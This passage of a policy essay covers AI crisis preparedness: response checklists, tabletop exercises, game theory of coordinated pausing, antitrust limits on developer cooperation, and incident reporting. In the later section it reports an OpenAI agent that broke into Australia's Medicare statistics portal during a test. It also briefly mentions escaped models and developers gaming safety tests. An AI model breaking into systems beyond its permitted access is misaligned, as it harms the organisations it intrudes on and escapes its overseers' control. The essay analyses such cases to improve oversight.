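Their two immediate recommendations require so little that they make sense whatever the ratings turn out to be. A government should name a lead institution for each class of AI crisis and check which developers, suppliers and foreign regulators its officials could call. *AI Preparedness*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, has a longer list, which shows how broadly the idea of a robust policy can be interpreted. It includes hiring AI experts into government at close to industry pay, which would help in most of the pilot's scenarios. It also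 includes a unified European capital market, which would take years to create and would not help locate an escaped model.

### Response checklists

Mengesha and colleagues deliberately left out triggers, so their method covers what a government should have ready but not when to use it. A response checklist fills that gap for a single organisation by setting out what named people will do in the first hours and days of a particular crisis. It is meant for a moment like February 2020, when some people could see that a pandemic was coming but most governments had not yet acted. Without a checklist, an expert may have no plan beyond flying to the capital and calling everyone they know.

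Writing one takes an organisation perhaps a few days. The staff choose between one and three crises they consider most likely and write down the tasks for each. The guess will probably be wrong in some respects, but many of the tasks and telephone numbers will be the same. A small policy institute preparing for the escaped model might write entries like these:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A developer or government confirms that a model is running outside its control |
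| Tasks | Within two hours, one person checks the facts with the developer and another cancels the director's meetings |
| Contacts | Mobile numbers for four officials, their deputies and the aides who read their messages |
| Draft texts | A one-page briefing, a list of existing legal powers and terms for a temporary halt, with names and dates left blank |
| Revision | Every January and July, someone rings each number and rereads each draft |

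The staff then work out what each task on the list requires beforehand. If a task is to brief the minister's adviser and nobody has met her, they should arrange a meeting now. If a task is to circulate the terms of a halt, someone has to write them, and an engineer has to check whether they would work. This may be the most valuable part of the exercise, since it finds gaps even if the crisis never comes.

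The trigger is hard to get right. Take the hypothetical 30 percent yearly risk of a crisis used earlier, which is about 3 percent a month. Suppose a warning sign appears before 80 percent of crises, but also in 10 percent of quiet months. When the sign appears, the chance that a crisis is really beginning is

(0.03 × 0.8) / (0.03 × 0.8 + 0.97 × 0.1) ≈ 0.2.

Four out of five alarms would be false. If an institute told ministers each time that the emergency had arrived, they would soon stop listening to it, and they might stop listening to other experts too. But fear of this embarrassment pushes people to wait until everyone agrees. A sensible list of responses therefore starts with steps that do little harm if the alarm is false, such as checking facts and updating drafts, and saves public statements for when the evidence is stronger.

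Some organisations reportedly found such planning useful after the Hugging Face breach. In a better-known case, the US National Security Council had a 69-page pandemic playbook before COVID-19, with step-by-step instructions for the White House. The playbook was ignored, according to the headline of KFF Health News' *NSC's Pandemic Handbook Listed Out Step-By-Step Instructions For The White House* (2020). In late March 2020, states and hospitals were competing with one another and with the federal government for masks and gloves. Under the playbook, the government would have started buying protective equipment at least two months earlier, according to a Politico report quoted by Political Wire (2020).

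An administration official told Politico that newer policies had replaced the playbook. But its advice on masks was good, and hospitals would have been better off if someone had followed it. The officials in charge in 2020 had inherited the playbook from a previous administration. Officials are more likely to follow a playbook that they have written, or have at least practised using.

### How a tabletop exercise works

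A tabletop exercise is a rehearsal in which people play decision-makers in a simulated crisis. *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises* (Borchers, 2026) describes small groups that work through a complex scenario under time pressure. Instructors give every team the same prompts, and each team decides on its own response. For example, a facilitator might announce that a stolen AI model has appeared online, give the players 20 minutes to advise the prime minister, and then tell them what happened as a result. The exercise doesn't use a real network, so it is cheaper than a technical simulation and suits managers and officials as well as engineers.

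Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, distinguish tabletop exercises from two other kinds of rehearsal, decision games and full-scale wargames. A decision game takes an hour or two. Players answer questions about a prompt and explain their reasoning, but their answers usually do not change the story. A full-scale wargame can last more than a week and take a year to plan, and a team of umpires works out the consequences of each move. Tabletop exercises fall between the two in scale, and one facilitator can often run them.

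The organisers also need to know what the exercise is for. War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, distinguishes games meant to teach the players from games meant to answer a question. A teaching game can exaggerate a danger to make it memorable, but the same exaggeration would distort the results of a game meant to find out what officials would do.

### Three governments face the same crisis

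With Britain's AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila, RAND Europe ran three exercises for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 officials played Cabinet members. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues published the findings in July 2026 as *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*.

In the first of two turns, criminals were using a model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The players' government had publicly backed and funded the model's fictional developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a mistake and damaging a national asset. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable open model with few safeguards. The government lost the leverage it had over FlowGPT.

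The officials lacked an agreed threshold for when an AI incident becomes a national crisis, and spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They also had no baseline assessment of how exposed critical infrastructure was, so they could not tell which systems to protect first. They had no independent way to evaluate the model and had to rely on what its developer chose to tell them. International negotiations were too slow to help.

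Participants in the discussions thought it would be more useful to give specific information to the most exposed organisations than to issue a broad public warning or stay silent. They also thought governments could use public funding and contracts to obtain more information from developers. They did not resolve whether to share intelligence about the attacks only with a few trusted allies or with many countries, possibly including adversaries.

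Some of these findings depend on how RAND wrote the scenario. The conflict over a national champion arose because the script included one. All the players in a session represented a single government, so the slowness of foreign negotiations probably reflects the facilitators' or players' assumptions rather than talks between real delegations. The missing threshold is stronger evidence. If senior officials could not say what counts as a national AI crisis, their government probably had no usable definition, or had one they did not know about.

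This work agrees with Mengesha and colleagues on several points, including the need for independent verification. That is mildly reassuring, because one group rated capabilities on paper and the other watched officials. But both drew on much the same literature about AI risk, and neither tested whether the proposed remedies would work.

### Playing out an AI race

Intelligence Rising, a game that began at Oxford and Cambridge, covers years of AI development rather than a single emergency. It has four teams, usually two governments and two technology companies. In each turn, every team commits to its moves without knowing the others'. A team can take only two policy actions per turn, so it has to prioritize. It also divides its research effort among branches of a "technology tree" of possible advances. The facilitator then reveals all the moves at once and works out the results, tracking each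 team's budget and its military, diplomatic and cyber power.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues reported on 43 games, played between September 2020 and July 2024, which took almost 200 hours. In answers to structured questions, the three senior facilitators reported that races between the teams were destabilising and that cooperation between countries was crucial for avoiding catastrophe. International agreements kept emerging, but so did doubts about whether they would hold. Companies' interests often clashed with those of their governments, cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises could change the direction of a game.

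Players repeatedly reached agreements that then proved fragile, which is the most useful observation for coordination. It suggests that researchers should spend at least as much effort on how an agreement survives cheating and changes of circumstance as on how to get rivals to sign one.

The evidence for it is limited, though, because the findings are the recollections of three people who helped develop the game. The game's stated purposes include raising awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, and its rules simulate a race, so the finding that races are dangerous was partly assumed from the start. A more informative experiment would randomly assign groups to versions in which agreements are either easy or hard to check, and compare how many agreements last until the end.

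### What exercises can and cannot prove

Exercises are best at revealing gaps. If the players need a legal power and the lawyer in the room says that it does not exist, the government has found a real gap, even if the scenario is artificial. If three officials each believe that their own ministry is in charge, one exercise is enough to show that responsibility is unclear. Finding no gaps proves much less, because a different scenario might have exposed one.

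Predicting real behaviour from a game is harder, because a player who orders a company to shut down its best model loses no money, votes or friends. Executives may be braver in a game than they would be when answering to shareholders, and officials may act more responsibly than usual because their colleagues are watching. Players could also act less responsibly, as people sometimes take risks in games because nobody will get hurt.

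Repeating a scenario helps a little, because it can show whether a decision came from one forceful player or tends to recur. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes another RAND exercise, Robot Insurgency, which was run four times, each with a simulated committee of the president's most senior security advisers. But if half of all such groups would make a certain choice, four groups would still all make it one time in sixteen. Even a hundred runs would measure only what people do in exercises.

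Supporters of wargames often cite the US Navy, whose officers used games and exercises between the world wars to explore how aircraft carriers could fight independently of battleships. *Midway to Milliseconds* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says this helped at the Battle of Midway in 1942, where three American carriers ambushed a Japanese fleet. The example supports long practice with a new technology, but the Americans could set the ambush because they had broken a Japanese naval code. The Japanese navy had also rehearsed the operation. By the usual account, an umpire ruled that two of its carriers had been sunk, and the admiral in charge overruled him.

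The US Army War College has long treated exercises as a way to learn from mistakes. Its online journal, War Room (2026), quotes a visitor who wrote in 1914 that the college's officers played "to profit by the very mistakes made". An exercise can serve this purpose without predicting anything, provided that someone corrects the mistakes afterwards.

### When nobody acts on the lessons

The US Department of Health and Human Services ran an exercise called Crimson Contagion from January to August 2019. In the scenario, an influenza virus spread from China and killed 586,000 Americans. The draft report, marked "not to be disclosed", described repeated "confusion" during the exercises, according to a New York Times story summarised by What the Fuck Just Happened Today (2020), a daily news digest. COVID-19 reached the United States a few months later. On the day the story appeared, President Trump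 said that nobody had known there would be an epidemic of this scale.

Crimson Contagion rehearsed a response to influenza rather than a coronavirus, as Britain's planners had, but much of what it exposed was still relevant. Participants were unsure who was in charge and where to get equipment, and both problems recurred during the COVID-19 pandemic. This gives some support to planning around capabilities, because a government that had settled those two questions for influenza would have been better prepared for COVID-19.

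An earlier exercise reached the right people but still had little effect. On 13 January 2017, a week before Trump took office, Barack Obama's team took Trump's incoming officials through several pandemic scenarios. Just Security's *Timeline of the Coronavirus Pandemic and U.S. Response* lists the lessons, including that days and even hours matter and that the country needs a single coordinated response. By 2020 many of the officials who attended had left the government. An exercise held once every presidential term is probably too rare, because officials take their training with them when they leave.

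The exercises do not deserve all the blame for this. The draft report on Crimson Contagion was dated October 2019, and no department could have rebuilt the national supply of masks by January without money from Congress. But deciding who was in charge would have cost almost nothing. Organisers could likewise sort their findings by cost, assigning each cheap fix to a named official with a deadline and putting a price on each expensive one so that a minister has to accept or refuse it.

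In July 2027, a year after RAND published its European findings, someone could follow up by asking the three governments whether they have written down a threshold for an AI crisis, assessed their exposed infrastructure and found evaluators who do not depend on the developer. Rerunning the second turn of the exercise with the officials then in post would take an afternoon.

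## How rival developers could agree to hold back

In the Intelligence Rising games, players kept reaching agreements and then doubting that the others would honour them. Real developers have the same problem. Two companies may both want more time for safety work, but each may keep developing AI because it expects the other to.

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI, describe rival developers as facing a collective action problem. Everyone would be better off if everyone cooperated, but each developer expects to gain by not cooperating. The paper counts a company as cooperating if it keeps spending an acceptable amount on testing, security and studying social effects. Cooperating companies can still compete on everything else.

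Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but they do not usually cut safety to a minimum, because regulators, courts and customers make unsafe drugs expensive for the seller. Askell and colleagues thought these pressures were weaker in AI. Customers cannot easily judge how safe a model is, much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it, and a disaster could cost more than the company can pay. Askell and colleagues also assumed that being first is valuable, but conceded that this might be wrong, since some research on other industries finds that latecomers often do better.

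### A game with two developers

Suppose two developers have each learned that their next model may be dangerous, and each must decide whether to pause without knowing what the other will do. The table shows hypothetical payoffs for one developer. The other has the same payoffs with the roles reversed.

| | The rival pauses | The rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| This developer pauses | 4 | 0 |
| This developer continues | 3 | 2 |

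Let p be the developer's estimate of the chance that its rival will pause. Pausing has an expected payoff of 4p, and continuing has an expected payoff of 3p + 2(1 − p). Pausing is better when

4p > 3p + 2(1 − p), which means p > 2/3.

A developer that sees a 60 percent chance that its rival will pause will therefore continue, since it expects 2.6 from continuing and 2.4 from pausing. If the rival reasons the same way, both continue and get 2, although neither is reckless and both would have preferred to pause together and get 4.

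More generally, if a is the payoff when both pause, b for pausing alone, c for continuing alone and d when both continue, the required belief is

p > (d − b) / [(a − c) + (d − b)],

provided that a is greater than c and d is greater than b. Askell and colleagues identify five factors that make cooperation more likely. One is the belief p, and the others are the four payoffs.

| Factor | Change in the game | Belief needed to pause | What advance work could do |
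|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | p rises | Still 2/3 | Let developers see one another's plans and past conduct |
| Shared upside | Both pausing pays 5, not 4 | 1/2 | Plan joint safety research so that a pause achieves more |
| Low exposure | Pausing alone pays 1, not 0 | 1/2 | Draft a short pause that lapses if rivals do not join |
| Low advantage | Continuing alone pays 2, not 3 | 1/2 | Write penalties into a contract, or get cloud companies to refuse service |
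| Shared downside | Both continuing pays 1, not 2 | 1/2 | Collect evidence of the danger that both sides accept |

With these numbers, changing any payoff by one point has the same effect, so researchers could begin with whichever is easiest to change. That may well be exposure, since a company risks much less by stopping for two weeks, with a fixed date for reviewing the decision, than by stopping until everyone agrees that its model is safe. But an exit clause also lets one company's refusal release all the others.

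Now suppose that the payoff for continuing alone is 5. Pausing is better only if 4p > 5p + 2(1 − p), which would require p to be greater than 2. No probability is that high, so the developer continues whatever it believes. Trust does not help, because even a developer certain that its rival would pause would get 5 by continuing and only 4 by pausing. Somebody has to change the payoffs first. A penalty of 2 would reduce the payoff for continuing alone to 3. If the developer thought it had only a 50 percent chance of being caught, the penalty would have to be 4 to have the same effect, so the size of the penalty depends on how well the parties can verify one another's conduct.

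Askell and colleagues expect the problem to be worse when the leaders are close together, because a company that carries on alone has more to gain. They also point out that companies deal with each other repeatedly, so one that breaks its word may suffer for it later. Analyzing only a single round therefore makes cooperation look harder than it usually is. This is less reassuring if AI advances so quickly that one broken promise could settle who leads the industry.

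Nobody has measured these payoffs for real developers, and they probably differ with the length of the pause. When OpenAI and Anthropic held back separately in 2026, they had no promise that their rivals would do the same. In the game above, a developer that expected its rival to continue would never pause. The companies must have thought that, for those few weeks, pausing alone would set them back less than the game assumes, or that continuing would be more dangerous. Some useful restraint may need no agreement, and researchers could concentrate on pauses too long for any company to accept alone.

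### When nobody knows where the danger begins

The game assumes that both developers know what they are trying to avoid. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested what happens when people know that a disaster is possible but not what will set it off. They designed their experiments, published in 2012 and 2014, with climate change in mind.

In the first study, students played for real money in groups of ten. Each player could contribute up to 20 chips, ten costing 10 cents each and ten costing €1 each, and every chip contributed returned 5 cents to each member of the group. If the group contributed too few chips, every player lost €15. The players could discuss a target and make pledges beforehand, but the pledges were not binding. Some groups knew that they needed 150 chips to avoid the loss. Others knew only that the number needed was between 100 and 200, with every number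 equally likely.

Most groups that knew the threshold reached it, but groups that did not know it contributed so little that disaster was practically certain. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference. In the 2014 study, Barrett and Dannenberg varied the width of the range in which the threshold could fall. Groups often succeeded when the range was narrow but almost always failed when it was wide.

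The incentives explain much of this. If the threshold is known to be 150 and the other nine players have contributed 135 chips, the last player can save €15 by contributing 15 chips, which cost €6. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip within that range reduces the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That reduction is worth 15 cents to the player who contributes the chip, or 20 cents with the 5-cent return, but an expensive chip costs €1. Each player is therefore better off leaving it to someone else, even though the chip is worth €2 to the group.

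*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) cites the 2014 study as a warning for AI, where developers disagree about how much risk is too much. Mengesha attributes the failure to players' uncertainty about how others would respond. But an uncertain threshold weakens the incentive to contribute even if everyone else can be trusted. Showing companies one another's plans would therefore solve only part of the problem.

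The results apply to companies only loosely. The students risked a few euros on one decision, whereas developers risk billions and deal with one another for years. The students were also equals who all suffered the same loss, while one developer may be far richer than another and may escape most of the damage it causes. One student could make up for another's stinginess, but one careless developer could cause a disaster however cautious the rest were. A company's restraint is therefore decisive if all its rivals hold back, but may achieve nothing if one does not.

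Even so, the experiments give a reason to agree on a precise test before a crisis. Rivals who do not know where the real danger begins could still promise to pause when a model completes a particular cyberattack in a laboratory. A model just over that line would hardly be more dangerous than one just under it, so the line would influence companies only if crossing it had a definite consequence, such as a fine.

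### Coordinated pausing

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) describes a scheme based on tests of this kind. Three imaginary developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, can illustrate its steps.

1. Each developer has its frontier models tested for dangerous capabilities. Alder's new model proves able to break into a bank's computers without help.
2. Alder stops training the model and any similar ones. It does not release them, and it holds back research that would help others to build them.
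3. Birch and Cedar learn of the result and pause their own similar models. They also restrict access to similar models that customers already use.
4. Alder isolates the model, protects it from theft, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards. Birch and Cedar take whatever measures their own models need.
5. The developers resume work once the models meet a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the threshold that triggered the pause.

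This pause starts only when someone finds a danger and covers only related work, unlike a general moratorium. Experts seem to like the principle. Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 in which 93 percent agreed that developers should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. But the question did not cover whether a developer should also stop when a competitor's model fails, which is the part of the scheme that would burden developers most.

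Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to get rival developers to pause their work. In the first and weakest, developers promise nothing and pause because of public pressure. In the second, they sign a contract with one another that includes penalties. In the third, each developer signs a contract with the same outside auditor, who tests all their models, tells every company when one fails, and decides when work can resume. In the fourth, the law requires the tests and pauses. Alaga and Schuett prefer the auditor in the short run and a law eventually.

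The paper does not define two of its most important terms, which are the result that counts as failure and the degree of likeness that makes models "similar", though it suggests comparing their design, size, training data and computing power. If Alder's model fails, Birch will have good reason to argue that its own is different. Barrett and Dannenberg's results suggest that this vagueness could make the agreement fail. Engineers from the three companies could resolve much of it in advance by sorting existing models into groups and seeing where they disagree.

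Companies could also abuse the scheme. A developer might train its model to pass the known tests, or release a different version from the one the auditor saw. Alaga and Schuett note that the version of GPT-4 that outsiders tested before its release differed from the one OpenAI released. A leading company could report a false danger to halt its rivals' work, and one that had fallen behind could do the same to catch up. Secret tests and protection for whistle-blowers would make this harder. Penalties alone may not be enough, since courts often order a company that breaks a contract to pay damages rather than to carry it out. A rich developer might simply pay, unless the fine rose with its revenue.

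If companies pause large training runs but keep improving their methods on small models, they could make a sudden leap when the large runs start again. Banning all research would prevent this but would also stop the safety work that the pause is for. Some methods of making models safer also make them more capable. The companies therefore need to agree on which experiments may continue and how much computing power those experiments may use.

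Developers outside the agreement could use a pause to catch up. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett thought fears about China were overblown because pauses would be short, Chinese companies were behind, and American export controls limited their supply of chips. At least two of those reasons can change from year to year, so anyone proposing a pause would have to check them again. Alaga and Schuett also acknowledge that there is no empirical evidence for the scheme's benefits. Companies could start collecting some by holding a one-day rehearsal of a pause, using a made-up test result. They could measure how long it takes to notify everyone and find out which training runs each company believes it must stop.

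### A registry of response plans

Mengesha's proposal covers a wider group and requires less of its members. Developers, cloud companies, operators of essential services such as electricity, and government agencies would each write down how they intend to respond to particular emergencies. A public authority would keep the plans in what Mengesha calls a Scenario Response Registry.

An independent panel with rotating members would choose the scenarios. For each scenario, every organisation would file an if-then plan in a standard format, stating what would make it act, what it would do, and what money and staff it had set aside. The registry's staff would compare the plans and look for gaps. After exercises and real incidents, the panel would revise the scenarios and the organisations would revise their plans.

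In the planning example of the escaped model, the developer might plan to ask the cloud company to switch off the copies within an hour. The cloud company might plan to act only on a government order, while the agency might assume that the developer needs no order. Each plan is reasonable by itself, but together they leave the model running. Anyone who read all three beforehand could find the problem in an afternoon, and a few telephone calls would fix it.

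Mengesha thinks openness might improve coordination a good deal even without legal commitments. In the two-developer game, openness works by changing p, which it can lower as well as raise. If a rival discloses that it plans to continue until a court stops it, a cautious developer becomes less willing to pause. The government would still benefit from learning this before the crisis, because it would know to have an order ready.

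A filed plan may also be insincere. Mengesha observes that companies often prefer vague promises, which leave them freer to bargain with regulators and change their minds. The proposal therefore includes rewards for good plans, such as lighter regulation, access to public computing power or eligibility for government contracts. An organisation might also post a bond and lose it if it failed to act when its own conditions were met. A bond would change the payoffs as well as the beliefs, but it would also tempt organisations to set conditions that will almost never be met, so someone would have to judge the conditions as well as check whether the company kept its word.

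Mengesha lists other ways the registry could fail. The panel could choose the wrong scenarios, as Britain's planners did when they prepared for influenza. Companies or officials could take over the panel and steer it towards scenarios that suit them. People might also mistake a complete set of documents for readiness, so the smallest useful version includes regular tabletop exercises as well as scenarios, willing participants and someone to review the plans. The registry could start with a few developers and one cloud provider, and it would be worthwhile if it exposed even one contradiction like the one above.

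### Which agreements break antitrust law

Both schemes involve competitors sharing their plans or limiting what they produce, and antitrust law exists largely to prevent that. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually treat some kinds as illegal "per se", including agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output, and a company cannot defend one by showing that it did some good. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

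Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, applied these rules to AI developers. He concluded that testing jointly, reporting incidents and sharing safety methods would probably survive a legal challenge. Sharing release dates or pricing plans would be riskier, because rivals could use them to compete less. A joint pause is the riskiest, because a court could see it as a plain agreement to restrict output.

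Felstead also examined the four versions of coordinated pausing.

| Version | What keeps developers to it | Main weakness | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure and whistle-blowers | Nobody can enforce it | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Contract between developers | Financial penalties | A company can pay and carry on | Considerable, and perhaps illegal per se |
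| Shared auditor | Separate contracts with the auditor | Developers may not trust one body with so much power | Uncertain, but lower if the tests are objective |
| Legal requirement | A regulator that can impose fines | Laws take time, and companies lobby to weaken them | None, because companies are obeying the law |

The shared auditor is the hardest case under antitrust law. Alaga and Schuett, who are not antitrust specialists, hoped using a third party would avoid the problem. Felstead was less confident, because one company's failed test would still stop another company's production. He thought the companies could at least argue for the rule of reason if the auditor were independent and had little discretion.

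Even the rule of reason may help less than it seems to, because courts weigh effects on competition rather than lives saved. In 1978 the US Supreme Court heard the case of an engineers' society that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that cheap engineering endangered the public. The court rejected this defence, reasoning that Congress had already decided in favour of competition. A developer that defended a joint pause by citing the danger of its models would have to explain why its case was different.

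Antitrust lawyers disagree about whether an agreement to slow AI development is lawful. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* (2026) reports that David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, believes that agreements to prevent a catastrophe are lawful because they increase output in the end. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies created their own legal problem by calling for a slowdown, when they could have promised to develop safety procedures together, with later releases as a side effect. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* (2026) likewise warns that a court would view "we will collectively slow capability development" very differently from a promise to fund safety research jointly while each company sets its own timetable. Wording alone will not make a disguised pause lawful, but it may matter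 for an agreement that is mostly about research.

Competition law can also stop companies from agreeing to limit safety improvements. Clubic reports that the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion because they had worked together on cleaner exhaust technology and then agreed not to do better than the law required. AI developers that adopted a common safety standard could likewise come to treat it as a maximum. An agreement could guard against this by stating that any member may test more strictly or pause for longer.

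Felstead claims more broadly that uncertainty deters even lawful cooperation. He relies mostly on the companies' own statements, and they have an interest in looser rules. Uncertainty has not prevented all cooperation, since OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models in 2025. The deterrent may be stronger for unreleased models, which reveal more about a rival's plans.

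### Exemptions and guidance by December 2026

American developers could already use a few protections, though none fits a joint pause well. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason. If the partners notify the government and later lose in court, they pay only actual damages instead of three times as much. But the law does not cover agreements that restrict what the partners may sell. Felstead proposes a narrow exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, last a limited time and are open to review.

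A 2015 US law allowed companies to share technical information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law. It might cover details of how an AI agent broke into a server, but probably not a warning that an unreleased model deceives its operators, and certainly not an agreement to pause. Congress also gave the law an expiry date, so companies cannot rely on it indefinitely.

In December 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which share responsibility for antitrust law, withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. According to a July blog post, aicentral's *The "Safety" Cartel*, the agencies asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026 but had not yet issued one.

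The question became urgent in September 2026, when Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for certain conversations about safety. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, responded that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulation and an antitrust exemption. He was giving his personal opinion, but his concern is reasonable, because an exemption could weaken competition among the leading developers while new rules kept newcomers out. OpenAI said it needed no waiver for the safety talks it was already holding with Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

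Part of the disagreement is about what the exemption would cover. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, relaying a Bloomberg report, describes a proposal by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff to let companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that AI companies also asked Congress and regulators for permission to slow down together, which would go much further. Under the Banks-Schiff proposal, a developer could tell its rivals that a model had escaped, but it would still take a legal risk by asking them to stop training.

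Senators tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). One unnamed source told Bloomberg that the bill already included the Banks-Schiff proposal. In late November, Congress had still not passed the bill, but lawmakers hoped to do so by the end of the year (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). So no special exemption for AI safety appears to have been in force at the start of December, and it was unclear whether the final bill would contain one.

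The Justice Department was reportedly considering guidance in the autumn, but does not seem to have published any by December. Its antitrust chief, Stanley Woodward, had offered to meet any developer with a specific concern, according to Mondaq's legal commentary *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. He also mentioned a 2014 policy statement that reassured companies about sharing information on cyber threats. A similar statement on AI could help developers share warnings and run joint tests. It would not bind private plaintiffs, who bring most American antitrust cases, although judges might find it persuasive.

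Developers can send the Justice Department a proposed agreement and ask whether it would sue, without waiting for a general statement. This procedure is called a business review. The department may say that it has no present plan to sue, say that it would sue, or decline to answer. Felstead suggests that companies may have avoided the procedure because they fear the department will decline to answer, which could leave them more exposed than before. A review usually takes months, so a company that first asks during a crisis will probably get its answer too late.

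Under the Defense Production Act, a law for mobilising industry, the president can also have officials arrange voluntary agreements between companies for national defence. Companies that follow these agreements gain some protection from antitrust suits. The government used this power during COVID-19 to let companies coordinate medical supplies, but the agreement took effect only in August 2020, five months after the president declared a national emergency. Drafting an agreement for AI developers and having antitrust lawyers review it before a crisis could save much of that time.

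## How governments and developers could work together in an emergency

Even with antitrust protection, a group of developers could not order a foreign cloud company to switch off its machines or send inspectors into a rival's data centre, so governments would have to become involved. Someone would notice the problem and tell a government, and an official with legal power would decide what to do. Other governments would need to be told, and everyone would then want proof that the others were keeping their promises.

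### Noticing the problem and reporting it

A 2026 incident shows how slowly the first two steps can go. In the early morning of 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines as part of an internal test. It failed to get unpublished data from one health agency, then broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the aftermath from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister gave to parliament.

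| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Length |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach until OpenAI's security team had documented it | 19 June to 12 August | 54 days |
| Until OpenAI told the agency that runs the portal | 12 August to 10 September | 29 days |
| Until the prime minister's office and the national cyber officials knew | 10 to 19 September | 9 days |
| Until the public knew | 19 to 24 September | 5 days |

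Some reports give other dates for the breach. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) gives the date as 18 July, which is probably a mistake for 18 June, the date in the United States when it happened.

The damage was small. The agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no sign that it had opened patients' records. OpenAI said it had spent the weeks after discovering the breach "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

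OpenAI then sent its warning at 2.42 am to an address where members of the public report security flaws. The agency had a 24-hour security centre, but its staff checked that inbox once a day and found the email almost 36 hours later. KBIA reports that ministers were not confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave officials a technical briefing on 22 September.

Several laws and codes set much shorter deadlines than the 29 days OpenAI took. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The European Union's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, allows two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. From January 2027, New York will allow 72 hours.

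Probably none of these rules required OpenAI to tell Australia anything. California's definition covers loss of control of a model only if it causes death or injury, though it also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. A report under California's rules would have gone to the state's emergency office, not to the Australian government. Australian law requires operators of critical infrastructure to report a serious cyberattack, in some cases within 12 hours, but that duty falls on the victim, which had not noticed the attack.

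All these deadlines start when the developer discovers the incident, so even a 24-hour limit would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI discovered the breach. OpenAI found it only because it went back over what Information Age describes as "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". A law could shorten the delay before discovery by requiring developers to monitor agents with internet access in real time, or to review the records within a week.

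For the second stage, governments could copy the EU's general cybersecurity rules, which require a company to send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report about a month later. Under similar rules, OpenAI could have told Australia on 13 August that one of its agents seemed to have entered the portal, and checked the details afterwards.

Fear of punishment may also make companies slow to report. The Australian inquiry is considering whether OpenAI committed a crime, and a company in that position will want its lawyers to review any report before sending it. American aviation partly solves this problem by usually waiving penalties for pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days, unless it involved a crime or an accident. A similar rule for AI could reward prompt reporting while still allowing prosecution for recklessness or concealment.

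The third stage is the easiest to fix. A government can publish one telephone number for AI incidents, staff it day and night, and give the staff a list of people to contact. Developers can test the number twice a year. Australia has set up a taskforce to review how it handles such incidents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, and plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

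A developer may also fail to notice a problem or decide not to report it. California protects employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks, and an EU panel of independent scientists can send a formal alert to the European Commission's AI Office. Neither measure helps much if the evidence is in company records that nobody has read.

### Who can order a shutdown

A government that knows about a problem also needs the legal power to act on it. In the earlier planning example of an escaped model, officials might want to make the developer stop using the model and the cloud company shut down the copies, and to prevent anyone from starting new ones.

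| | Most relevant powers | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Export controls, court orders, and emergency powers over foreign transactions and communications | No statute names an official who can stop a domestic developer from training or running a dangerous model |
| European Union | The Commission can make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model | The power covers models on the EU market and gives no general control over data centres |
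| United Kingdom | Ministers can make temporary emergency regulations | Nobody has prepared such regulations for AI in public, and they would not reach machines abroad |

The American government has several powers, written for other purposes, that it could use in an emergency. It has already used export controls against two Anthropic models, and on 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote this interim rule. The White House can evidently restrict access to computing power quickly. But export controls concern foreign access, and a model can be dangerous even if all its users are American.

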